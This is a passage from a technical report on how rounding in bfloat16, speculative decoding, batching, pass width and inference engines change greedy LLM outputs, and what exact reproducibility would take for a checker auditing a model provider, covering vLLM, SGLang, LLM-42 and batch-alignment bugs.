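The coarse steps of bfloat16 explain these numbers. Between 16 and 32, adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding one logit up or down by a single step can close a margin of 0.125. In one maths answer, the reference token at position 95 was "her", with a margin of 0.25. In the speculative run, "her" and "family" had exactly the same logit at that position, and the software's tie-breaking rule selected "family". The padded run made the same switch. Rounding only had to produce a tie for the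 token to change. Khan and R did not examine the tie-breaking rule.

### Pass width and cache noise

Rounding noise in a speculative pass can come from the width of that pass and from cache entries that earlier wide passes wrote. To separate these effects, Khan and R ran the reference's text through the model in several ways, keeping the tokens the same, and compared the logits with the reference's at 5,253 positions from 42 maths prompts.

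They measured the noise by how far it could move a rival token past the winner. Let $D_j$ be the reference's logit for token $j$ minus the other pass's logit, and let $a$ be the other pass's top token. Then

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \max_j\,(D_j - D_a)\right)$$

with $j$ running over the 16 highest-scoring tokens. If the other pass has a margin larger than $S$, the reference must pick $a$ too. Suppose a wide pass gives A a logit of 20.25 and B a logit of 20, while the reference gives 20.125 and 20.25. Between the two passes, B has gained 0.375 on A. That exceeds the wide pass's margin of 0.25, so the reference picks B.

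| Pass | Cache entries written by | Mean $S$ | Positions with a different top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens wide | one-token passes | 0.078 | 40 |
| One token wide | wide passes | 0.117 | 42 |
| Five tokens wide | wide passes | 0.120 | 37 |
| Whole text at once | the same pass | 0.145 | 43 |

A one-token pass is nearly as noisy as a wide speculative pass when both read a cache filled by wide passes. As a control, Khan and R rebuilt the cache with one-token passes and reproduced the reference's logits exactly, so the noise does not come from a mistake in how they replayed the text.

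The effects of width and cache are not additive. At 19 positions, one of them alone changed the top token but the two together did not. Noise changes the top token only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, and a second source of noise can just as easily restore the original order.

The last row of the table matters most to a checker because a replay runs the whole text through the model at once. Even if the provider generated each token in its own pass, without speculation, the checker's top token would differ from the provider's at about 8 positions in 1,000, or about four in a 500-token text.

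### Recomputing the close calls

Only tokens with small margins are at risk, so Khan and R tried to repair speculation with a margin gate that recomputes just those. When the wide pass's margin is above a threshold, the software keeps its token. Otherwise it discards that token and uses a one-token pass to choose. They set the threshold at 0.375, the 99th percentile of $S$ on the 42 maths prompts, which sent about one token in nine to the one-token pass.

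The gate hardly helped. With it, 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 of the same 100 without it. The one-token pass was reading a cache full of entries from wide passes, so it picked up their noise. Khan and R then tried an idealized gate, which recomputed a token exactly where the wide pass disagreed with the reference. This still left 49 of 100 outputs different, so the problem was the cache, not the choice of positions to recompute.

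The repair worked once the software also rewrote the cache entries for all the generated tokens, using one-token passes, before choosing between tokens with close scores. The table shows how the result depends on the threshold and on how much of the cache the software rewrote.

| What the software recomputes at a close call | Threshold | Outputs that differ | Target passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
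| Nothing (ordinary speculation) | none | 61 of 100 | 0.75 |
| The token only | 0.375 | 58 of 100 | 0.86 |
| The token and the last 16 cache entries | 0.375 | 19 of 60 | 2.37 |
| The token and all generated cache entries | 0.375 | 0 of 100 | 7.24 |
| The token and all generated cache entries | 0.125 | 0 of 100 | 3.55 |
| The token and all generated cache entries | 0 | 15 of 45 | 1.59 |

The reference needs 1.00 pass per token, so the gate that restores its text takes seven times as many passes as decoding without speculation. Each prompt had about 13 close calls, and each rebuild rewrote an average of about 60 tokens, since the text was half finished at a typical close call. This added roughly 800 passes for 125 tokens of text. A threshold of 0.125, one bfloat16 step, halves the number of passes and still restores every text. A threshold of 0, which catches only exact ties, misses some of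 the changes.

A smarter program could rewrite each cache entry once instead of repeatedly. But if every entry needs a one-token pass, the program must run at least one pass per token, and speculation saves nothing. Khan and R did not prove that every entry needs one, though rebuilding only the last 16 entries left almost a third of the texts different.

The threshold works well as a detector. Khan and R tested it on 138 prompts not used to set it, including 60 from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). Speculative passes produced a different top token from the reference 309 times, and each time their margin was 0.375 or less. So the margin identifies where rounding alone could have changed the text, though recomputing those places is too expensive for a provider.

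### Giving every pass the same width

Fixed-width decoding makes every pass after the prompt five positions wide, instead of using one-token passes as the reference. Drafted tokens fill the available positions when the drafter has any, and filler tokens fill the rest. Speculative and plain runs therefore use the same kernels on the same shapes, and five-wide passes write every new cache entry in both.

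The two runs produced the same text on all 100 prompts. With drafts, fixed-width decoding took 0.75 passes per token, the same as ordinary speculation. In a rough timing on 12 prompts, it took 68% of the reference's time, compared with 71% for ordinary speculation. A provider could therefore turn drafting on and off without changing the text, with almost no loss of speed. Both runs differed from the one-token reference on 66 of 100 prompts, slightly more than ordinary speculation did.

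To explain this, Khan and R compared the full logits from passes of different widths, bit by bit, at 2,459 positions. A one-token pass never matched any wider pass they tried, from 2 to 32 positions. Widths 2 and 3 always matched each other, as did widths 4, 5 and 6, but widths 2 and 5 matched at only 76.5% of positions. On this machine, the widths fall into groups that share a kernel, and the one-token pass is in a group of its own. Ordinary speculation switches between groups as the number of drafted tokens changes. Other GPUs and libraries may group the widths differently.

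The one-token reference is not necessarily more accurate than the speculative passes. Khan and R also ran the model in float32, which uses 16 more bits per number than bfloat16, and counted the positions, out of 5,380, where each bfloat16 run picked a different top token. The one-token reference differed at 34 positions and the speculative passes at 24. These counts are too small to show that speculation is more accurate, but they give no reason to think it is less accurate.

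### Larger models and finer number formats

The main results come from one small model, one drafter, one graphics card shared with about eight other jobs, and texts of at most 128 tokens. Where there were no differences in 100 prompts, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 4%.

Khan and R repeated part of the work on Qwen3-1.7B. On the same 45 prompts, speculation changed 31 outputs of the larger model and 27 of the smaller one. Cache noise was again larger than the noise from pass width. With the threshold carried over from the smaller model, the gate left 30 of the 45 outputs different with the stale cache and none with the rebuilt cache.

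Other groups have measured models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *FACT* (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with trained drafters that propose a tree of 256 candidate tokens. In bfloat16, speculative and plain decoding picked the same token at 99.0% of 12,800 positions, given the same preceding text. All 128 disagreements occurred where the top two logits were at most two bfloat16 steps apart, and about 92% of them were exact ties. This rate of 10 disagreements per 1,000 positions is close to the 7 per 1,000 that Khan and R found for their speculative passes, despite the different model, GPU and drafter. In float32, *FACT* found no disagreements at 52,224 positions.

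Speculative outputs diverged from plain greedy decoding much less often in float16, whose steps are eight times finer than bfloat16's. *Text Speeding Itself Up* compared 2,700 speculative outputs of 100 tokens from Mistral-7B, run on an Apple computer, with plain greedy decoding and found that 94% were identical, while Khan and R found 40%. The finer format explains why fewer outputs diverged, since only 1.1% of Mistral's positions had a margin as small as those where its texts diverged. It may not explain the whole gap, because the model, hardware and prompts also differ.

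The Mistral experiment also shows that the drafter matters little. The 161 changed outputs came from 45 prompts. A given prompt's output diverged at the same position, to the same token, with any of three drafters, and outputs changed at nearly the same rate with drafts of three, five and eight tokens. Sampled text under the standard rule changes with the drafter, but here the changes depended on where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Two thirds of the changed outputs later shared a run of eight tokens with the original.

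*FACT* and Khan and R both tested speculation with the same number format on both sides of the comparison. A checker who uses a different format adds another source of changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware, without speculation. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between formats. Du and colleagues warn that a difference in format alone may prevent an auditor's copy of a model from reproducing a logged text.

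Du and colleagues also built a margin gate. When the top tokens' scores are close, it recomputes in float32 only the model's last step, which turns the final layer's output into logits. On one type of GPU this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed generation by less than 4%, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight or more. A gate that adds little computation can therefore recover some of the agreement between formats, while the stale-cache gate recovered almost none of the agreement between pass widths.

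### Whether the answer changes

A different text can still give the same answer. Khan and R checked this on the ARC questions by comparing the option letters named in the outputs. Speculation changed 60 of 77 texts. In 52 of those 60 pairs, both texts named a letter, and the letters always matched. Across all the arrangements that changed texts, the letter changed in 2 of 192 pairs. The test is narrow because it covers short explanations of multiple-choice questions. Most of the maths answers hit the 128-token limit before reaching the final number, so Khan and R could not compare them.

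Longer chains of reasoning are less stable. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between bfloat16 and float16, 19% of its answers to school maths problems changed between right and wrong. *FACT* tested speculation itself on 60 maths problems and 60 coding tasks and found no clear change in the scores, but the samples were too small to rule out losses of 7 percentage points on maths and 3 on code. A score can also stay the same while many individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

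### Different GPUs and different engines

A checker may have different hardware from the provider as well. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this on greedy text without speculation. They ran four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in vLLM under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The number of GPUs matters because each GPU computes part of a sum, so changing the number changes the order of addition, as the same team explains in *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a plain-language summary of the work.

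In bfloat16, the outputs for over 90% of the 500 problems in one maths benchmark differed across the 12 set-ups, compared with 2.2% in float32. Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, or almost three problems, in bfloat16, 5.74 points in float16 and zero in float32. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so even the finer steps of float16 leave many chances for the text to change.

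Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one such divergence. In one set-up the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in another it gave each about 46.6%. The first pair corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, exactly one bfloat16 step at the size of these logits, and the second is a tie. Here different hardware produced the same pattern that Khan and R found with drafting.

Full float32 doubles memory use and running time, so few providers would choose it. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to float32 just before use. Fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged with LayerCast, and it used 34% less memory than full float32.

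The choice of inference engine can affect a model's accuracy even more than the GPU does, though often for a simpler reason than rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference library, Hugging Face's transformers, using the same weights, float16, greedy decoding and one request at a time. On school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. This 16.6-point gap was the largest in the main comparison. In a repeat of the test on a different GPU, the best and worst engines were 17.2 points apart.

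Most of Ollama's shortfall came from hidden settings. Ollama added a start-of-text token to a prompt that already had one, and it applied an unrequested penalty for repeated words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7 in a separate test. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which had neither problem, scored within 0.3 points of the reference on this test.

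Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues had aligned the settings. Some came from reusing cached parts of earlier prompts, which splits the prompt into different chunks and changes the order of addition. Others came from ties, where two tokens have the same float16 logit. PyTorch, the library that runs the reference, always takes the tied token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy, one of the five engines, took whichever token its parallel search returned. Such an engine might not reproduce its own text, and even an exact copy of the provider's logits would not show a checker which tied token the engine had picked.

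### What an exact match would require

If a checker regenerated each greedy output one token at a time and rejected any that differed, it would reject 60% of the honest outputs produced with speculation on Khan and R's prompts, and 69% of those produced in a batch of four. With longer answers, it would reject nearly all of them. The checker also couldn't treat a mismatch as a sign of speculation, because padding and batching cause the same kind of change where the top tokens are nearly tied.

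A checker could fairly demand an exact match only if both sides used the same prompt tokens, decoding settings, rule for ties, number format, engine, and type and number of GPUs. They would also need the same pass width, because the cache keeps results from every earlier pass. Fixed-width decoding makes matching the width practical. The provider announces a width and drafts however it likes, and the checker runs the same width with any drafter. The provider's own text would be an ideal draft, since the checker could confirm five tokens in every five-wide pass if the provider was honest, though Khan and R did not test this. Their fixed-width runs handled one request at a time. A busy server would also need batch-invariant kernels, or a system such as LLM-42 that replays part of the work in a fixed shape.

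A checker without such an agreement can replay the text and count the mismatches. Khan and R's data give an idea of how well this count separates rounding differences in honest runs from cheating. They ran versions of Qwen3-0.6B that need less compute along the reference texts for 100 prompts (12,407 positions) and recorded how often each version's top token differed from the reference's.

| Model that scored the text | Positions with a different top token |
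|---|---|
| Full model, whole text in one pass | 0.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.6% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 5.0% |
| Last layer skipped | 14.1% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 19.1% |

In a real check, the quantized model would write the text and the full model would score it, the reverse of the setup here, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that a checker could catch 4-bit weights within about a hundred tokens. Telling 8-bit weights from the rounding differences of an honest run would take roughly 2,700 tokens, if mismatches were independent and the checker accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

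The size of the margin at each mismatch adds information that the count lacks, but the checker should not reuse the 0.375 threshold. Khan and R set it for five-wide passes, and replaying the whole text is noisier, with a 99th percentile of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.75 for $S$. The threshold has to come from honest runs scored the same way as the suspect texts. Token-DiFR, a later replay method in which the seed is known, also sets its tolerance this way.

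## vLLM and LLM-42: engines built to make the tokens agree

A checker who counts mismatched tokens has to tolerate a few, because rounding differences can make even two honest runs produce different tokens. Some engine developers are trying to remove these rounding differences, so that a request gets the same tokens regardless of what else the server is doing. If they succeed, a single mismatched token will be evidence of a fault.

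### What vLLM's developers promise

In their documentation, vLLM's developers call speculative decoding lossless in theory and in their tests, though they do not guarantee stable log probabilities. But their greedy test for EAGLE drafters, which generates text for a set of prompts with and without speculation, passes if more than about 60% of the pairs match exactly. NickLucche lowered the threshold from 66% in *Fix flaky test_eagle_correctness test* because the test kept failing intermittently. A low threshold is reasonable when rounding changes as many texts as Khan and R found, but the test could miss a bug that spoils a few texts in a hundred.

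### Why the same request gets different rounding

Thinking Machines argued in 2025 that the GPU's parallelism, which engineers often blamed for this variation, does not cause it. The order of addition depends on the cores' timing only if they use atomic adds, which let each core add to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The forward pass of an LLM normally contains no atomic adds. Its kernels either give a whole sum to one core or split it into fixed portions and combine the results in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same bits every time.

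A server that processes exactly the same set of requests will therefore return the same texts. But each user controls only one request, and the others determine the batch size and therefore the rounding, so the result looks random to the user. Servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

This effect produced the 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy runs mentioned earlier. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and generated 1,000 tokens per run. The most common text came up 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When Thinking Machines switched to kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

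### Kernels that always add in the same order

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If one core adds them from left to right, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If two cores take two numbers each, their partial sums are 100 and 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

GPU kernels often make this kind of choice, for example in a matrix product, where each entry of the result is a sum of thousands of terms. When the matrix has many rows, the kernel cuts the result into tiles, and each core computes all the sums in its own tile. When it has few rows, as in decoding for a handful of users, there are too few tiles to keep the cores busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, an approach called split-K. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant version uses the same configuration for every shape, which wastes some capacity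 on small batches.

RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector by its average size, also adds up many numbers. Its batch-invariant kernel assigns each row to a single core, even when other cores are idle.

Attention, the step in which a token gathers information from all earlier tokens, is harder because its sums run over the key-value cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 entries, and the cache holds 80 entries when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the old entries and two for the new. If all 128 entries arrive together, it needs only four blocks, and the additions happen in a different order. Thinking Machines avoid this by writing the new entries into the cache before the sum begins. They also fix the size of the pieces into which a kernel splits a long cache. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces based on the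 amount of work, so they might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, while the batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Under these rules, a token's result does not depend on how many other positions of its own text the pass computes. A scoring pass five positions wide should then give the same bits as five one-token passes, and greedy speculation should return exactly the same text as plain decoding. Fixed-width decoding achieves the same thing by keeping every pass equally wide, but engines are moving away from constant widths. *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) describes a drafter, DSpark, that estimates each guess's chance of being accepted, so the engine can decide at every step how many guesses to score.

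The kernels slow the server down. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds and its first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

### The EAGLE test that failed on one type of GPU

vLLM's developers adopted these kernels as an optional mode and wrote a strict test of the mode with speculation. The test runs one prompt greedily through two copies of the engine. One has an EAGLE drafter that makes three guesses, so its target model computes four positions per pass, and the other decodes one token per pass. The test passes only if the two texts of 100 tokens are identical.

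The test sometimes failed on the L4, an Nvidia data-centre GPU that the project used for automated testing. The engineer who investigated kept notes, written with help from Anthropic's model Claude, titled *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*. On a pair of A100 GPUs, the test passed all 20 times the engineer ran it. On the L4, the speculative and plain outputs diverged at token 81 in one failure and at token 33 in another. The A100 text matched the speculative engine's output from failed L4 runs, which suggested that plain decoding had drifted.

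One possible cause was the scheduler, which hands out work before earlier results have come back, but the engineer traced its logic and found no fault. The next possible cause was the model's last layer, which turns the final vector for each position into logits. In batch-invariant mode, vLLM replaces the ordinary matrix kernels with its own. The code for the model's other linear layers checked whether the mode was on, but the code for this one did not, so it kept using an ordinary kernel whose rounding depends on the pass width.

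The engineer added the missing check, but the test still failed. This time the texts diverged at token 32, where the speculative engine and plain decoding each picked the token the other had picked there in the earlier failure. The fix had changed the logits, but something earlier in the model still depended on the pass width.

The engineer then suspected RMSNorm. The test used torch.compile, a tool that fuses operations and generates new GPU kernels for them, and the compiled version of RMSNorm appeared to bypass vLLM's replacement. When the engineer forced vLLM to use the replacement, the test passed. Luka Govedič, another vLLM developer, asked for a direct demonstration. The engineer compiled RMSNorm by itself on an L4 and ran the same row of data alone and as one of four rows. All 4,096 numbers matched, so the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete, although the change based on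 it had stopped the failures.

The test passed consistently on the L4 when the engineer switched off both torch.compile and CUDA graphs (recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine can launch with a single call). When the engineer switched off only CUDA graphs, the test failed again, with the same pair of tokens as in one of the original failures. Compilation alone is therefore enough to break batch invariance on this GPU, but the engineer did not find out which compiled operation is responsible.

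The developers kept the fix to the last layer, which corrected a real bug on every type of GPU. They moved the test to the newer H100 and set it to run without compilation on older chips. GitHub issue 39096 remained open for batch invariance with compilation or CUDA graphs on Nvidia chips older than the H100's generation. While it was open, a provider could have turned on batch invariance on an L4, served the right model, and still failed an exact comparison.

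### What vLLM supports now

According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page, the batch-invariant mode was still in beta in late 2026. It runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's GPUs, and a vLLM plugin adds support for two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have checked it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-R1, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss and Qwen3-0.6B, the model that Khan and R used.

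A more recent change may help on the L4. On that chip's generation and the next two, batch-invariant mode now runs without torch.compile for bfloat16 models whose matrix kernels the developers have tuned. They made the change so that the kernel's tile sizes can follow the batch size. They don't present it as a fix for the EAGLE failure, but it removes torch.compile, which was enough to cause that failure.

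Speculative decoding was never the main purpose of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), vLLM's list of work on the mode, includes support for speculative decoding under "nice to have", with a remark that it might be hard. The EAGLE test on the H100 covers only one drafter, so a pass is evidence only about that drafter on that GPU.

### SGLang's deterministic mode

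SGLang offers a similar deterministic mode, built on Thinking Machines' kernels. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, announced it in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which reports tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The developers ran prompts 50 times in varied batches and counted the different outputs. In the hardest case, where prompts of different lengths shared the same opening, the ordinary engine returned up to 18 different outputs for one prompt. The deterministic mode returned only one output for each prompt in every case.

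It took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention kernels and 45% to 55% longer with the third. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

The developers also had to change how SGLang handles long prompts. It processes them in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and fills each chunk from the prompts that are waiting. When a 6,000-token prompt shares a chunk with part of another, where the second is cut depends on the length of the first. The deterministic mode cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, the size of the fixed pieces in its attention kernel.

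For sampled text, SGLang's deterministic mode uses Gumbel-Max with noise derived from a seed, and this extends at least partly to speculative decoding. An ordinary SGLang server uses a request's seed when it decodes without a drafter, but under speculative decoding the seed takes effect only if the operator turns on deterministic mode, according to its *Deterministic Inference* documentation.

SGLang's documentation on speculative decoding, however, lists UNO, a method in which the target model drafts for itself with a small set of extra weights, as incompatible with the mode. It also describes the standard acceptance test as an option operators can turn on for some drafters. With that option, a seed fixes the text only for a given drafter and draft length. LMSYS's 50-trial tests compared batches but reported no runs with a drafter, so they don't show whether text generated with and without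 speculative decoding matches token for token.

### How LLM-42 corrects tokens after the fact

Batch-invariant kernels slow every pass to keep rounding from changing the output in the few cases where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, presents a system built on SGLang that lets rounding vary and afterwards corrects the tokens it has changed.

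It relies on a property of ordinary GPU kernels. A kernel may add in a different order for each input shape, but for a given shape it treats every row alike and does so every time. If a pass always contains the same number of tokens, a token's result doesn't depend on where it sits in the pass or on what the other tokens are. Gond and colleagues call this position invariance. A request goes through these steps:

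1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it into a batch with other prompts, so the first output token is reproducible.
2. It generates more tokens in the usual way, with fast kernels and in whatever batch is running.
3. When a request has filled a window of, say, 32 tokens, the server replays the window through the same model in one pass of fixed size. If the text ends early, filler tokens complete the window.
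4. It compares the replay's choices with the generated tokens, from left to right. It commits all tokens up to the first mismatch, then commits the replay's own choice at that position and discards the rest.
5. It overwrites the window's cache entries with those from the replay, removes the entries for discarded tokens, and continues from the last committed token.

With a window of four, the replay takes the last committed token and three generated tokens as input and chooses four tokens. If the first three match the generated tokens, the server commits all four. If only the first matches, it commits that token and the replay's second choice. Every replay commits at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. Users only see committed tokens.

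Step 5 cleans up the noisy cache entries that made Khan and R's margin gate fail. Their repair took a lot of computation because it had to match a one-token reference. In LLM-42 the wide replay is the reference, so one pass both checks the tokens and cleans the cache.

Replaying tokens in small windows leaves most of the GPU idle and took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, against 0.05 for a window of 512. But larger windows lead to more discarded tokens, because the server must throw away everything after a mismatch. For Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts arriving at 12 requests a second, the server had to generate 6.8% extra tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore replay small windows from several requests together. Eight windows of 32 make a pass of 256 tokens, which keeps the GPU busy, and the server discards at most 31 tokens per mismatch.

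### How often LLM-42 rolls back, and what it costs

Gond and colleagues ran 4,096 requests for each of eight workloads. All the requests were available from the start and required deterministic output. They replayed eight requests at a time in windows of 64 tokens. The table gives the results for five of the eight workloads.

| Workload | Rollbacks in 4,096 requests | Tokens generated again |
|---|---|---|
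| Research papers as prompts (about 7,000 tokens) | 3,351 | 10.97% |
| 1,024 tokens in, 512 out | 1,536 | 2.41% |
| Chat prompts | 96 | 0.32% |
| 2,048 tokens in, 512 out | 4 | under 0.01% |
| 512 tokens in, 256 out | 0 | 0% |

Even in the worst case, requests averaged less than one rollback each. When requests arrived over time, the batch size and the rounding changed more often, and typically more than 6% of tokens were generated again.

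LLM-42 has its largest advantage over batch-invariant kernels when only a few users need reproducible text. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the whole server uses the slower kernels, while LLM-42 replays only the requests whose users ask for reproducibility. Gond and colleagues measured a server's total output in four situations.

| Requests running together | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary requests | 845 |
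| 11 ordinary requests | 931 |
| 11 requests, one of them deterministic, in SGLang | 415 |
| 11 requests, one of them deterministic, in LLM-42 | 911 |

In the eight workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the workloads, but 6% slower on the chat prompts. If the server was also lightly loaded, users waited longer for responses with LLM-42 than with SGLang's deterministic mode, partly because each replay pauses every request on the server.

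Gond and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels to matrix multiplication. On their GPU, Nvidia's standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second and Thinking Machines' kernel peaked at 194, a loss of 63%. Thinking Machines had reported a loss of about 20%, probably because the GPU and matrix shapes were different. The comparison also used a pre-release of the first SGLang version to include the mode. Developers have since tuned some of these kernels, at least in vLLM, so the gap may be narrower now. All the speed measurements use one 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, although the team also checked that outputs were reproducible with several Qwen models and on up to four GPUs.

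Despite the "speculation" in its paper's subtitle, LLM-42 has not run with a drafter. The target model generates its own candidate tokens, and Gond and colleagues list integration with speculative decoding as future work. The design seems compatible with a drafter, since the replay determines every committed token, however the server produced the candidates. The simplest combination would check each guess twice, once in the scoring pass and again in the replay. A fixed-size scoring pass could do both checks, as fixed-width decoding already does for a single request, but a server handling many requests would have to batch their scoring passes into one constant shape.

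### What exact agreement gives a checker

When the provider and checker can reproduce each other's results bit for bit, the checker doesn't need a tolerance, and one mismatch is enough to catch a provider who secretly uses 8-bit weights. With rounding noise, a checker counting mismatches would need about 2,700 tokens to catch the same provider. If the 8-bit weights changed the chosen token at only 1% of positions, which is less than the 1.6% that Khan and R measured with some rounding noise included, a 300-token text would contain at least one mismatch 95% of the time.

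A checker can also do this without generating anything. Under LLM-42, every committed token is what a fixed-size replay would choose, so the checker could process the prompt, feed the provider's text through in windows of the same size, and compare the model's choices with that text. Gond and colleagues mention audits as a use for deterministic requests, though they did not test an outside checker. With batch-invariant kernels, the checker should be able to replay the whole text in a single pass, because the number of tokens processed together no longer affects the result. For greedily decoded text, the checker wouldn't need to know whether the provider used a drafter or which one.

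However, both sides need much more in common than the model. Thinking Machines note that their results may change with a different type of GPU or version of PyTorch. Kernel developers keep retuning their code for speed, so an update on one side can make the results differ. Two GPUs get the same sum whichever order they add their partial results in, but with more GPUs the order can change the rounding. At launch, SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs and needed new code for more. vLLM now keeps the order of addition constant, except for certain unusual layer sizes.

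Two different engines produce identical bits only if someone makes them run the same kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers of vLLM and of TorchTitan, a library for training models, did this for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They examined every kernel call in the forward pass and copied vLLM's operations into the training code. The bits then matched, but the training run was 2.4 times slower, and the developers warn that any slight change to either copy of the model's code would break the match. Writing an independent engine would otherwise be a good way for a checker to catch bugs in the provider's engine, but the checker can't expect the results to match exactly.

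LLM-42 can't reuse cached work from earlier turns of a conversation or from other requests that begin with the same text, because prompt processing and decoding round differently. A chat service that reuses such work heavily would lose a large saving. A provider using LLM-42 must also tell the checker the window size, in addition to the engine, hardware and number format that any exact comparison requires. For sampled text, the checker also needs the seed and the sampler and, if the engine applies the standard acceptance test, the drafter and its settings.

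## Faulty batching and relaxed acceptance: speculation that changes the distribution

Most of the mismatches so far came from rounding or from how the software uses random numbers. In exact arithmetic, the provider would still draw from the target model's distribution. Some engines draw from a different distribution, which can result from a bug in handling several requests at once, a shortcut in replacing rejected guesses, or a rule that deliberately accepts guesses the target model would not have picked.

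### How a batch falls out of line

GPUs compute on rectangular arrays, so an engine that processes several requests together usually stores each request as a row and pads the shorter rows to equal length. Plain decoding adds one token to every row per pass, so the rows stay the same length. With speculation, one row may gain five tokens while its neighbour gains one, and the rows become uneven.

Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right*, work out what an engine must do to repair the rectangle after each round. A correct implementation has to keep four conditions:

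- Padding and text add up to the same length in every row.
- Position numbers, from which the model works out the order of the tokens, count only real tokens and run from 0 without gaps.
- The attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore, covers exactly the padding.
- Each cache entry belongs to the token now at its place, and none belongs to a rejected guess.

Suppose one row holds 10 tokens of text and another holds 8 with two padding tokens in front. In one round the first row gains one token and the second gains five. The texts are now 11 and 13 tokens long, so both rows must be 13 long. If $L$ is the old length, $L'$ the new one and $a$ the number of tokens a row has gained, the row's padding changes by

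$$\delta = (L' - L) - a$$

This is $3 - 1 = 2$ for the first row and $3 - 5 = -2$ for the second. The engine has to move each row's cache entries by that row's amount and recompute the mask and the positions. Otherwise, the target model combines the new tokens with the wrong keys and values, and its probabilities are not conditioned on the row's actual text.

Two research prototypes contain such mistakes. BSP, from 2023, leaves the rows ragged and masks the rejected tokens, but its position numbers drift from round to round. DSD, from 2025, adds new padding every round without removing the old, and its padding, positions and cache fall out of alignment. Zhang and colleagues gave both the prompt "The weather today is" with Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, as the target. Plain greedy decoding continued with "not as bad as it was yesterday". BSP produced "not" seven times, and DSD produced two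 symbols for unknown tokens followed by "The perfect time".

### EQSPEC and EXSPEC

Zhang and colleagues' repaired method, EQSPEC, strips the padding from every row after each round, appends the new tokens, pads the rows again and shifts the cache to match. This takes up to 40% of the computation, and the share grows with batch size. Their other method, EXSPEC, avoids much of this work by keeping a pool of requests and grouping those that currently have the same length. It realigns rows only when it can't find enough matching requests.

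They tested the methods with greedy decoding in float16 and five guesses per round. The table gives the share of texts generated in batches of four that exactly matched the output of plain decoding run one request at a time.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 53.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| EQSPEC | 92.1% | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| EXSPEC | 90.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
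| BSP | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| DSD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report about 95% agreement for their own methods and attribute the mismatches to rounding and ties. The speculative decoding in Hugging Face's library supports this explanation. It matched plain decoding on 94.6% to 97.1% of texts, even though it handles one request at a time and so has nothing to align. The low figure for plain decoding on Vicuna is less serious than it looks, because those texts agreed for 98.2% of their length on average before the first difference.

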